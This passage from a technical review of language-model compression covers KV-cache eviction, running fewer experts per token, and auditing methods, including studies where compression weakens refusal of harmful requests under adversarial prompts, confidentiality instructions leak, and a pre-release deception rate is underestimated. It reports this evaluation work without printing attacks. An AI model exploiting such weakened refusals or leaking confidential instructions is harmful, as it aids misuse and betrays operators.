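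The gains are large for StreamingLLM, which had the strongest bias, but often small for the other methods. Five of the 20 gains are smaller than the margin of variation reported with them. When milder compression was included, from 10% upwards, fair eviction made K-Norm slightly worse on Qwen2.5. Fair eviction also changes the scores of SnapKV, TOVA and H2O by counting only attention from within the same instruction, so their gains do not come from equal shares alone.

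Both repairs depend on someone marking key words or boundaries in the prompt. Protecting tokens requires a person to know which words carry the instruction, and above 70% compression the protected words no longer fit in the cache. Fair eviction requires knowing where each instruction begins and ends, and it treats a token in one instruction as no more valuable than a token in another. Chen and colleagues suggest that a language model could find the key words or boundaries, or that software could treat each sentence as a separate instruction, but they did not test either idea. The boundaries are harder to find when the cache is compressed during a conversation, a case they did not study.

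Leaks can also occur without eviction. In a test with system prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words, the same kind of confidentiality instruction failed even with the full cache.

### Predicting future attention

An ideal policy would keep the tokens that later queries will need. In *ForesightKV*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to know those tokens in advance. They took reasoning texts that Qwen3-4B had already generated, recorded all the attention weights, and replayed each text with a small cache. At every eviction step, their "Golden Eviction" kept the tokens that would receive the most attention in a later stretch of the text. The table shows how much each policy raised the model's prediction loss when tokens were evicted every 256 steps. R-KV is another policy for reasoning models.

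| Policy | 1,024 entries | 2,048 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Eviction | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| H2O | 27.3% | 9.5% |
| SnapKV | 40.9% | 12.8% |
| R-KV | 41.0% | 16.1% |

With a cache of 1,024 entries, choosing different tokens avoided about three quarters of the damage H2O caused. Past attention is therefore a poor substitute for future attention in long reasoning. The H2O paper reported that the two worked equally well, but it tested older models with a fifth of the cache.

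The damage also varied between tokens. With R-KV and 1,024 entries, the loss on mathematical text rose by 147% for tokens that the original model had predicted with confidence and by 52% for the others. Because the loss on confident tokens starts low, a small absolute rise is a large percentage. But the errors on these tokens often involved numbers, symbols and names from earlier in the text, and one wrong number can make the rest of a solution wrong.

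Real software can't look ahead, so Dong and colleagues trained a small network to imitate Golden Eviction from each token's key, value and past attention. They then refined it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for limiting the damage to tokens the model had predicted confidently. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, models kept 92% of their performance with the cache limited to about 2,000 entries, and 99% with about 4,000.

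This makes the scores less likely to miss tokens needed later, but only to the extent that later text resembles the training texts, and a user's next question may not. Averaging also remains a problem, because the training target averages attention over each stretch of text. If one query in a stretch of 128 gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the rest give it none, its average is 0.007, so it ranks below a token that gets 0.02 from every query.

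*Make Each Token Count* trains small networks to give each token a retention score β between 0 and 1 when it enters the cache. The token's predicted usefulness after n steps is βⁿ. With β = 0.99 it falls to 0.37 after 100 steps, and with β = 0.9999 it is still 0.90 after 1,000. The score does not depend on recent queries, so a lasting instruction can rank highly even when nothing has referred to it for a long time. This works only if the network can recognise from a token's own representation that the token will matter later.

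*Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Kim and Park, 2026) describes a different method, which needs no training and follows chains of attention. If recent queries attend to a theorem, and the theorem attended to a definition 40 pages earlier, the definition gains importance even if no recent query attended to it directly. An instruction that no such chain reaches still ranks low.

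### Scoring the effect on the output

Attention weights leave out the values. DropKV takes them into account by calculating how far the output would move if one token disappeared. Without token j, the remaining weights are divided by 1 − pⱼ, and the output changes by

Δⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ) · ‖a − vⱼ‖

RAZOR uses the same formula for removing one expert. Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.10 and its value lies at a distance of 1 from the output, while another has a weight of 0.05 and a distance of 4. Removing the first token moves the output by 0.11, and removing the second moves it by 0.21. Ranking by attention evicts the second token first, although removing it changes the output almost twice as much.

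Zhang and colleagues tested the method on RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks, using inputs of 128,000 tokens and keeping 5% of the cache. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Full cache | DropKV | SnapKV | StreamingLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 82.0 | 79.6 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 87.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 | 16.9 |
| Mistral-7B-512K | 89.0 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 19.1 |

Scores fell more on some tasks than on average. On one retrieval task, Qwen scored 99.6 with the full cache, 81.6 with DropKV and 16.4 with SnapKV. With DropKV, Llama-3.1-8B lost less than a point on one question-answering test in LongBench, a set of more realistic tasks, but its accuracy at classifying questions from examples fell from 73.5% to 48.5%.

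DropKV therefore largely corrects the use of attention weight as a proxy for function, but it computes the effect of dropping a token only for the last eight queries of the prompt. In the email example, it would still drop the invoice number if all eight were about the delivery date. It also scores tokens one at a time, although interactions between tokens matter little for those eight queries. In brute-force checks on small sets, the joint damage was typically at most 1.16 times the minimum possible. These checks did not cover later queries.

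Many small effects can still add up. Li, Li and Lan (2026), in *MOMENTKV*, split the attention output into a part from the kept tokens, f_R, and a part from the evicted ones, f_E:

error = w · (f_E − f_R)

where w is the share of attention that the evicted tokens would have received. When H2O kept 128 of 4,096 tokens, w averaged less than 8%, but the output of the attention heads moved by more than 20% on average. The two parts pointed in almost perpendicular directions, so giving the kept tokens more weight could not replace what was missing.

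MomentKV therefore keeps a compact summary of everything it evicts: a count, the average key, the average value and a matrix that relates keys to values. It uses the summary to estimate f_E for each new query, so eviction loses less information. MomentKV beat the other policies tested on LongBench and RULER, but a summary of thousands of tokens is unlikely to reproduce one invoice number exactly.

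*Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CapKV, a method that aims to keep a varied set of tokens that can serve many possible queries. CapKV gives a high score to a token whose value differs from the others', which can protect a fact that nobody has asked about yet. It also weights each token by how well its key matches the average past query, so it can still evict tokens that are needed after the subject changes. Because it computes all the scores at once, two copies of the same fact can lower each other's scores, and CapKV may evict both.

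### When a smaller cache works better

Eviction can also improve results, because irrelevant tokens take attention away from useful ones. Suppose one useful token's comparison score is 5 points higher than every irrelevant token's, so its exponential is e⁵ ≈ 148 times as large. With 100 irrelevant tokens in the cache, the useful token receives 148 / 248 = 60% of the attention, but with 10,000 it receives only 1.5%. Evicting 9,000 of them raises its share to 13%.

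*Make Each Token Count* reports such gains. On seven tests of reasoning about images and video, a Qwen3 model with an average of 1,024 cache entries per head scored 103% of its full-cache result. SnapKV scored 58% with the same budget. In long conversations about images, a judge model rated the answers 4.09 on average with 512 entries per head and 3.57 with the full cache. Removing distractors may not explain the whole gain, because the researchers trained the retention scores partly to predict correct text, and the training data for the conversations came from the same source as the test.

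Kim and Park's method involves no training, so their results do not have that complication. With half the cache evicted, Llama-3.1-8B's average on LongBench rose from 45.4 to 47.5 and Qwen3-8B's rose from 47.3 to 48.9, while Gemma-3-12B's fell from 49.8 to 47.5. SnapKV lowered the average on all three models at every level of compression, so these gains depended on which tokens stayed in the cache as well as on how many.

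## Refusal of harmful requests when experts or tokens are dropped during use

A router weight reflects how well an expert suits a token, and an attention weight reflects how much the model draws on an earlier token. Neither measures whether the model will refuse a harmful request. Two 2026 studies measured refusal while software dropped experts or cached tokens from running models. Some models answered more harmful requests with fewer experts, but most of the apparent drop in refusals with fewer cached tokens came from a crude way of counting refusals.

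### Running fewer experts per token

Serving software can speed up a mixture-of-experts model by running, for each token, only some of the experts the router selects, usually those with the highest router weights. All the experts stay in memory, but the processor reads fewer of them at each step. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) kept about two thirds of the selected experts, and models generated text 15 to 28% faster when handling eight requests at once. With 128 requests, four of the six models they timed gained at most 5%, because that many requests together use almost every expert.

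An earlier study of twelve models recommended this setting because it preserved 98.8% of accuracy on average. Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether it also preserves refusal. They gave each of nine models 472 harmful requests, plainly and inside several kinds of adversarial prompt, and classified the answers with Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise harmful content. The table shows the results for prompts that discourage refusal.

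| Model | Experts run | Harmful answers before (%) | Change (points) | Answers turned harmful | Answers turned safe | MMLU change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 46.6 | +18.4 | 101 | 14 | −0.6 |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 24.2 | +9.5 | 56 | 11 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 43.6 | +6.6 | 63 | 32 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2-57B | 6 of 8 | 45.3 | +2.3 | 26 | 15 | −0.1 |
| Ling-lite | 4 of 6 | 41.7 | +0.8 | 42 | 38 | −1.6 |
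| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | 6.6 | −0.6 | 9 | 12 | – |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 4 of 6 | 37.5 | −0.6 | 55 | 58 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 of 8 | 10.0 | −4.2 | 4 | 24 | −1.8 |
| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | 86.9 | −5.3 | 11 | 36 | −0.8 |

The design is paired, so each request is its own control. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the change is (101 − 14) / 472 = 18.4 points. If running fewer experts had no consistent effect, about as many answers would turn safe as turn harmful. A few answers change even when the settings stay the same, because rounding on the processor varies with how the software groups the requests. When the researchers reran the original Qwen1.5-MoE with the requests in a different order, 9 answers turned harmful and 11 turned safe. Across 84 such comparisons on seven models, the net change never exceeded 2.75 points.

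The top three rises in the table are statistically significant, and so are the falls for Qwen3-30B and Moonlight. Running fewer experts therefore doesn't consistently weaken refusal, so an operator has to test each model.

An operator could easily miss the loss of refusals in Qwen1.5-MoE. On plain requests, 14 answers turned harmful and 14 turned safe, so the total number of harmful answers didn't change. On XSTest, a standard test of refusal, the model refused 97.0% of unsafe requests before the change and 95.5% after it. Harmful answers did rise under adversarial prompts, and a general loss of quality doesn't explain the rise. A version of the model with less precise weights lost more accuracy, but its rate of harmful answers was 8.5 points lower than the original's.

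### Human labels

Two people labelled 587 answers from Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite without knowing which version of the model had written each one. By their labels, the rise was about 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE and 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though the DeepSeek-V2-Lite rise is small enough to be chance. When they also counted partial answers, such as vague or unusable ones, the rises were about 17.0 and 4.7 points.

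It is surprising that Llama Guard 3 found a larger rise than people did, since random mistakes by a judge should make a change look smaller. If a judge catches a share s of the harmful answers and clears a share c of the others, and these shares are the same for both versions, then

measured change = (s + c − 1) · true change

For Qwen1.5-MoE, s was 0.988 and c was 0.669, so a true rise of 13.6 points should have appeared as 8.9 points. But the shares differed between the two versions. Llama Guard 3 counted most partial answers as harmful, and Qwen1.5-MoE wrote more of them when it ran fewer experts. False alarms therefore rose from 19.2% to 24.0% of requests, which added 4.8 points to the true rise of 13.6.

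The loss in Qwen1.5-MoE is real by either measure. The case for DeepSeek-V2-Lite is weaker, and the human labels did not cover OLMoE.

### The prompt and the first token

Most of the rise in harmful answers comes from using fewer experts while the model processes the prompt and writes the first token. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE answers that turned harmful, 92 already differed from the original answer at the first token. When the researchers used fewer experts only for the prompt and first token, then let the original model continue, this reproduced 91% of the rise in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE. When they instead used all the selected experts for the prompt and first token and fewer afterwards, at most 0.9 points of the rise remained in any of the three affected models.

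They also found a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Running fewer experts moved the last prompt token's vector towards the harmless side. Moving the vector back along this direction removed 97% of the increase caused by the first token in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE, but moving it along random directions did not.

The shift was about equally large for refusals that survived and refusals that failed, but they differed in how confident they had been. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 70% of the least confident third of refusals turned harmful, compared with 13% of the most confident third. A small shift can therefore reverse many refusals under adversarial prompts while leaving most test questions unaffected.

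DeepSeek-MoE-16B was an exception. It gave harmful answers 13.8 points more often when it used only half its selected experts, but its first token did not account for the increase.

### Experts, weights and cut-off rules

The three affected models do not rescale the router weights after dropping experts, so the experts' combined output also shrinks. Potraghloo and colleagues changed the experts and the weights separately to see which mattered. The table shows the change in harmful answers, in points.

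| Change | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer experts | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| Fewer experts, total weight restored | +12.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| All selected experts, total weight reduced | +4.0 | +8.1 | +4.2 |
| Lowest-ranked selected expert replaced by the next one | +11.9 | +6.1 | +5.3 |

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the smaller total weight is enough to explain the rise in harmful answers. In OLMoE, the rise comes largely from the smaller weight and the missing experts together, and in Qwen1.5-MoE the missing experts matter most. The ranking of experts is therefore not to blame in at least one of the three models. The choice of experts still matters, because replacing one per layer raised harmful answers in every model, even when the number of experts and their total weight stayed the same.

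The researchers also compared three ways to decide how many experts to keep. The first keeps a fixed number. The second, threshold skipping, drops experts whose weight is below a set fraction of the highest weight. The third, top-p routing, keeps experts until their combined weight reaches a set total. All three rank experts the same way, and the researchers set them to keep about the same number per generated token. The figure in brackets is the average number of experts kept at the last prompt token, which produces the first word of the answer.

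| Rule | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold skipping | −1.9 (3.4) | +1.3 (4.1) | +1.9 (7.2) |
| Fixed number | +18.4 (3) | +6.6 (4) | +9.5 (6) |
| Top-p routing | +30.1 (2.4) | +11.2 (3.2) | +8.9 (6.1) |

In every model, the rise was smaller when a rule kept more experts at that token. This fits the finding that the damage happens early, though top-p routing also did more harm to mathematics. The same importance score can therefore lead to either no detectable loss of refusal or a severe one, depending on how the software allocates experts across tokens.

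### Using all the selected experts at the start

The repair, also called SafeStart, runs all the selected experts for the prompt and the first eight generated tokens, then switches to the smaller number. With prompts that discourage refusal, it brought the change in harmful answers to −0.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, +0.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and +1.3 for OLMoE. It kept at least 85% of the speedup with 8 or 32 simultaneous requests, because most tokens come after the eighth.

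Potraghloo and colleagues then tested 889 new requests, with the settings and analysis decided beforehand. Using fewer experts raised the rate of harmful answers by 21.4, 5.8 and 10.3 points in the same three models. With the repair, the rises were 0.6, 2.6 and 0.8 points. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the researchers could not rule out a rise of 3 points, so the result did not meet their standard for being no worse than the original.

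The repair protects only the start of an answer. Under another kind of adversarial prompt, Ling-lite's rate of harmful answers rose by 12.5 points with the repair and 6.8 points without it. The researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat the repair.

The measured rise in harmful answers can depend heavily on the judge, as one extreme setting shows. When Qwen3-30B ran only two of its eight selected experts, the rate of harmful answers to plain requests rose by 30.3 points according to Llama Guard 3, but by only 1.5 points according to the HarmBench classifier. Nearly half of the answers that Llama Guard 3 newly classified as harmful consisted mostly of repeated phrases. The model had also lost almost all its ability in school mathematics, so many of the answers classified as harmful were probably nonsense.

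### Soft refusals after cache eviction

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compressed the key-value cache in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, and a similar problem accounts for most of the refusals that seemed to disappear. Each of the 200 harmful requests they gave Qwen2.5-3B followed a safety instruction and 2,048 tokens of neutral filler. After reading each prompt, the model answered once with the full cache and once with 30% of it. The eviction policy chose tokens by position alone, keeping the first four and the most recent.

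To determine whether the model had refused, the researchers scored the same answers with a keyword test for standard refusal phrases, the HarmBench classifier, and another language model acting as a judge.

| Measure (%) | Full cache | 30% of cache |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals found by keywords | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| Refusals found by the classifier | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Refusals found by the third judge | 95.0 | 95.5 |
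| Accuracy on 100 mathematics questions | 50.0 | 50.0 |

An annotator read 56 answers on which the keyword test and the classifier disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most were soft refusals, where the model declines without a standard phrase such as "I cannot". If the classifier is right, the keyword test caught about 99% of refusals with the full cache but only 81% with the smaller one. Eviction changed the wording of refusals much more than their number.

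Keyword tests miss soft refusals in intact models too. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a keyword test missed 41 of 94 refusals in answers from 32 models. The problem was milder in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of answers and a trained classifier agreed on 96.3%. A constant error would affect a model equally before and after it is changed, but the error can grow with the change. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) altered a model's internal activations and found that a keyword test agreed with an independent judge on only 60% of answers at a strong setting and 50% at the strongest, where the text became repetitive. The refusal rates reported for layer-pruned models also come from a keyword test, so they may be too low for the same reason.

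The drop in keyword refusals depended on which tokens stayed in the cache. SnapKV, which selects tokens by attention, kept about the same share of the cache and left the keyword refusal rate at 98.0%. Keeping the first 64 tokens instead of the first four raised the rate from 80.5% to 87.5%. Losing the safety instruction can't be the main cause of the drop, because the rate fell by 20.0 points even when the prompt had no such instruction. Without filler, the rate did not fall.

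Eviction may still have caused some real losses in refusal. On 200 requests from the official HarmBench collection, the refusal rate fell from 97.0% to 92.5% when measured by the classifier, and from 91.0% to 86.5% when measured by keywords. The drop in the classifier measure is statistically significant, but only narrowly, and Chen and colleagues ran many comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

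The results for Llama-3.2-3B are harder to interpret. Its keyword-based refusal rate fell from 96% to 39% with the smaller cache, while the classifier found 100% refusal both times. The two measures disagreed on 122 of the 200 answers written with the smaller cache, and the annotator read fewer than half that many answers in the whole study. The HarmBench classifier detects answers that carry out a harmful request, so it may also count incoherent answers as refusals.

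### AnchorKV

In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) report a larger loss of safety from dropping tokens, but they measured it with keywords. They tested FastKV, which uses attention to choose the tokens that pass on to a model's later layers. With 25% of tokens kept, the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 44.0% to 50.6%, and that of another set rose from 29.9% to 63.2%. These rates are averages over ten runs, so the larger rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But they counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, so some of the rise could be soft refusals. The results for Llama-3.2-3B show that a refusal rate measured by keywords can fall even further without any change in the classifier's verdict.

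Ni and Lao's repair adds a safety term to the importance score:

score = a − λ · ā · h

Here a is the token's attention score, ā is the average attention score, and h measures how strongly the token's key resembles those in harmful prompts. The engineer sets the strength λ. Suppose ā is 1 and λ is 10. A token with a = 3 and h = 0.2 scores 1, so it ranks below a harmless-looking token with a = 1.5. The method exempts the first four tokens and the 30% with the highest attention.

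With λ = 10, attack success fell from 68% to 13% in a single run, while the average score on the LongBench long-text tasks fell only from 47.6 to 46.6. With λ = 300, attack success rose to 78%, above the rate without the repair.

The repair's success is puzzling, given Ni and Lao's explanation of the original loss. They suggest that FastKV causes fewer refusals because it drops the harmful part of a prompt, yet their penalty makes the software drop more of the tokens that look harmful. The model may instead refuse because it has lost the content of the request. Ni and Lao observe that a model can fall back on stock refusals when this happens, and a keyword test would count those as successes. A trained classifier and human readers would have to check the answers to establish how much FastKV reduces safety and how much the repair restores.

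### Attributing a refusal loss to a score

Before blaming an importance score for lost refusals, researchers need to establish that the model answers more harmful requests, because refusal and harmful compliance are separate outcomes. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges agreed for 97.9% of answers on whether the model had refused, but agreed much less on whether an answer was unsafe. Switching judges raised the overall measured rate of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4%, while a difference between two types of prompt changed only from 11.5 to 9.9 points.

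A comparison between two versions of a model can thus be more reliable than either rate alone, but only if the judge makes the same errors on both. The judge's errors differed between versions of Qwen1.5-MoE because of partial answers, and between versions of Qwen2.5-3B because of soft refusals. People should therefore label a sample of answers from both versions, including some on which the automatic judges agree. Rerunning the original model shows how much of the change could be noise.

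Even a confirmed loss of refusals may have nothing to do with how experts or tokens were ranked. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou stored cache entries less precisely without dropping any. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity rose only 3%.

To isolate the effect of a score, researchers need a random control, as in the tests of refusal after weight pruning, and ideally a second score used to remove the same number of units. *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity Identifying Safety-Sensitive Experts in Sparse MoE LLM* (2026) reports that when equal numbers of experts were switched off, choosing them by gradient reduced refusal more than choosing them by activation in 24 of 25 cases. The number of missing experts therefore could not explain the difference.

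Potraghloo and colleagues found that running fewer experts can weaken refusal. They did not compare keeping the experts with the highest router weights to keeping a random subset of the same size from those the router had selected, so their results don't show which weakens refusal more.

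## Measuring losses that average scores hide

Potraghloo and colleagues counted the answers that turned harmful and those that turned safe. Engineers can compare any reduced model with its original in the same way, using the answers they already collected to measure accuracy.

### Counting flips

Suppose a model and its reduced version answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Reduced model right | Reduced model wrong |
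|---|---|---|
| Original right | 640 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 55 | 245 |

Accuracy on 1,000 questions falls only from 70.0% to 69.5%, but 60 answers go from right to wrong and 55 from wrong to right, so 11.5% of the answers flip.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed measuring compression damage by counting flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six ways of storing a model's numbers less precisely, accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. When they pruned weights with Wanda or removed the last layers, flips on MMLU rose steadily with the size of the cut while accuracy barely moved. Including changes from one wrong option to another would raise the multiple-choice figures by another 20 to 40%.

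Gains and losses nearly balance, which is surprising because a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins than right ones, so they change more easily. In one compressed Llama-2-70B, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

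If such a model started with 600 right answers out of 1,000, it would get 30 of those wrong and change 53 of its wrong answers. If it picked among the other three options at random, a third of those 53, or about 18, would become right. The actual share is typically higher because the right option is often the model's second choice.

### Separating damage from noise

Rounding alone flips some answers, as it did in the refusal tests. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran Llama-3.1-8B on about 25,000 questions with the same settings, then with different software, fewer processors and different hardware. Between 1.3 and 2.8% of the answers flipped.

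To test whether a model has become less accurate, they look only at the flips. If the compression did no net harm, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. In the example above, the chance of at least 60 losses in 115 flips would then be about 35%, so the drop in accuracy could easily be noise. If only five answers had flipped, all from right to wrong, accuracy would have fallen by the same 0.5 points, but the chance of that would be about 3%.

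The number of flips alone does not show whether a model is worse. In the same study, an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B flipped 8.7% of answers without lowering accuracy. Storing the key-value cache less precisely flipped 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, far too much to be noise.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the amount of change from its direction:

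change in accuracy = V · (2f − 1) / N

where V is the number of flips, f is the share of them that are gains, and N is the number of questions. In the example, f is 55/115 = 0.478, which gives 115 × (−0.043) / 1,000 = −0.005.

Even this calculation can hide a loss if the questions cover several abilities. Nearly all of the 60 losses might be in Swahili and the 55 gains in English. Engineers therefore need a separate count for each language, subject or group.

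### KL divergence and total variation

A reduced model can give the same answer with much less confidence, and many requests have no single right answer to mark. Two other measures compare the probabilities that the models give to the next token. If the original gives token v a probability of p(v) and the reduced model gives it q(v), then

KL divergence = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

total variation = ½ · Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

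The software runs both models on the same text and averages the measure over all positions. Suppose that at one position the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reduced model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Total variation is 0.1 and KL divergence is 0.022, and the most likely token has changed from the first to the second.

Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accuracy is Not Enough* that total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It lies between 0 and 1, while KL divergence has no upper limit and can depend heavily on unlikely tokens. For example, if the original model gives the less likely of two tokens a probability of 0.01 and the reduced model gives it one in a million, KL divergence is about 0.08. If the reduced model gives it one in a trillion, KL divergence rises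 to about 0.22, but total variation is 0.01 in both cases.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) tested how well each measure predicts changes in the most likely token. The study covered 802 altered copies of 19 open models on five collections of text. The alterations included weight pruning, layer removal and less precise storage. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of the ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. Unlike the flips above, these changes count whether or not the original token was right.

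Felicio then compared pairs of altered models whose rates of token change differed by at least 10%. The table shows how often each measure was lower for the model that had changed more tokens.

| Models compared | KL divergence (%) | Total variation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same original, same text | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Same original, different texts | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| Different originals and texts | 10.8 | 1.3 |

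KL divergence is therefore reliable for comparing methods within one experiment, but less so for comparing figures from different papers.

The main reason is averaging. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in probabilities, so a few badly affected tokens can dominate the average. Suppose every token in one text has a KL divergence of 0.001, while in another text one token in a hundred has 0.1 and the rest have zero, so both texts average 0.001. The number of changed tokens scales with the average square root of each token's KL divergence, which is 0.032 in the first text and 0.0032 in the second, so the first would have about ten times as many changed tokens. In Felicio's data, damage was concentrated on few tokens in school mathematics and spread more evenly in ordinary prose.

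The near-equality between token changes and total variation is an empirical pattern and can weaken. On code, the median ratio for one new model fell to 0.91. The study did not test expert removal or cache eviction. An engineer who can run both models on the relevant text can count the changed tokens directly, which takes no more computation than either measure.

Total variation also does not directly measure how many answers flip. Qamar and colleagues compressed the model Teuken-7B and tested it on questions about everyday physics. Accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.7% and 4.84% of answers flipped, but total variation was 0.56. They measured total variation over the whole vocabulary at the end of the prompt, while the test compares only the listed answers, so much of the shift may not have affected the choice.

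### Change and harm

None of these measures shows whether a change matters. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL divergence and nearly the same rate of token changes on school mathematics. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8 points.

Nikolić and colleagues found the same problem when choosing between good compressed models. Across 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, KL divergence had a correlation of −0.72 with the average test score, but among the 17 versions closest to the original, the correlation was zero. They also compared pairs of versions on programming problems that only one of the two had solved. The version with the lower KL divergence on a problem was the one that had solved it 42 to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A high KL divergence is therefore a useful warning of damage, but the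 measure is a poor way to choose between models that are nearly as good as the original.

Measuring divergence on fixed text also doesn't show how errors build up as a model writes, so engineers still need tests in which the model writes out its answers.

### Behaviours that random inputs miss

If a behaviour occurs on a share p of inputs, the chance of meeting it at least once in n random inputs is

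1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs once in a thousand inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 inputs is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 95%. Conversely, if a behaviour never appears in n inputs, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no side effects in a trial does not prove that a treatment has none.

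One input that requires the behaviour is also too few to show that a reduced model has lost it. In the coin-toss test, five losses with no gains is the smallest result that has less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. If one input in 1,000 requires the behaviour, a random sample needs about 9,200 inputs to have a 95% chance of including five that do. A targeted test needs far fewer inputs, because 100 that all require the behaviour contain as many relevant cases as 100,000 random ones do on average.

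Large developers face the same limit. OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model before release to estimate how often it will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method could not measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so targeted tests remain necessary. Estimates for more common behaviours can also be far off. Williams and colleagues predicted that one kind of deception would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but it occurred 35.2 times.

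Statistical methods can use a small sample to forecast risks in a much larger one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolates from the riskiest prompts. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

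In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) repeatedly adjusted artificial prompts to make a behaviour more severe, while tracking how rare those prompts were. They estimated the probability of runaway output length with as few as 200 evaluations, and also studied repetition, a common fault in layer-pruned models. These probabilities apply to the artificial prompts, not to ordinary use. The method also requires someone to define the behaviour first, so it cannot reveal a loss that nobody has thought of.

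### When there is no original model

The obvious reference for a model with pruned weights, layers or experts is the original model. For cache eviction, it is the same model with its full cache, and for merging, it is each fine-tuned model on its own task. For pruned training data, there is no such reference unless someone also trains a model on all the data.

Even with that second model, counting flips would mislead, because two models trained on identical data with different random seeds also disagree on some questions, which researchers call churn. A fairer test is to train several models on the selected data and several on a random subset of the same size, then compare the two groups on each class or ability. Hooker and colleagues used groups of 30 image networks this way to study weight pruning. For a large language model, even one extra training run may cost too much, and small trial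 models may not lose the same abilities as the large one.

### An audit procedure

For a model that has an original to compare with, these results suggest the following steps:

1. Before removing anything, list the abilities, languages, instructions and refusals that users depend on, and write a targeted test for each. The tests should use written answers where users need them, check the output format, and report the worst class as well as the average. For refusals, people should check a sample of the automatic judge's decisions.
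2. Run the original model twice to measure how many answers flip through noise.
3. Run the reduced model and a random control on the same inputs, and count gains and losses separately for each test.
4. Run all the models on a random sample of ordinary requests, and read the answers where the original and reduced models differ most. This is the only step that can reveal an ability missing from the list.
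5. If a loss appears, change the score or calibration data, or remove less, and repeat the audit with new questions. Otherwise the engineer may only be fitting the model to the test.

A round of testing with 200 questions for each of 20 abilities, plus 3,000 ordinary requests, requires 7,000 inputs. Running the original model twice and the reduced model and the control once each produces 28,000 answers. This usually takes little computing compared with recovery training, but writing the tests and reading the answers takes skilled people, especially in less common languages.

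Tests of this size detect only fairly large losses. If 20 of 200 answers flip between right and wrong, at least 15 must be losses, a net drop of 5 percentage points, before the probability of seeing that many by chance falls below 5%. Across 20 such tests, the chance that at least one meets that threshold through noise is about one in three. Kübler and colleagues correct for this by simulating how large the worst drop among several tests would be by chance.

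An engineer who wants to compute divergences later may need a lot of storage. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Nikolić and colleagues calculate that saving the original model's full probabilities takes about 500 GB per million tokens, but saving only the 60 most likely tokens at each position takes less than 0.5 GB.

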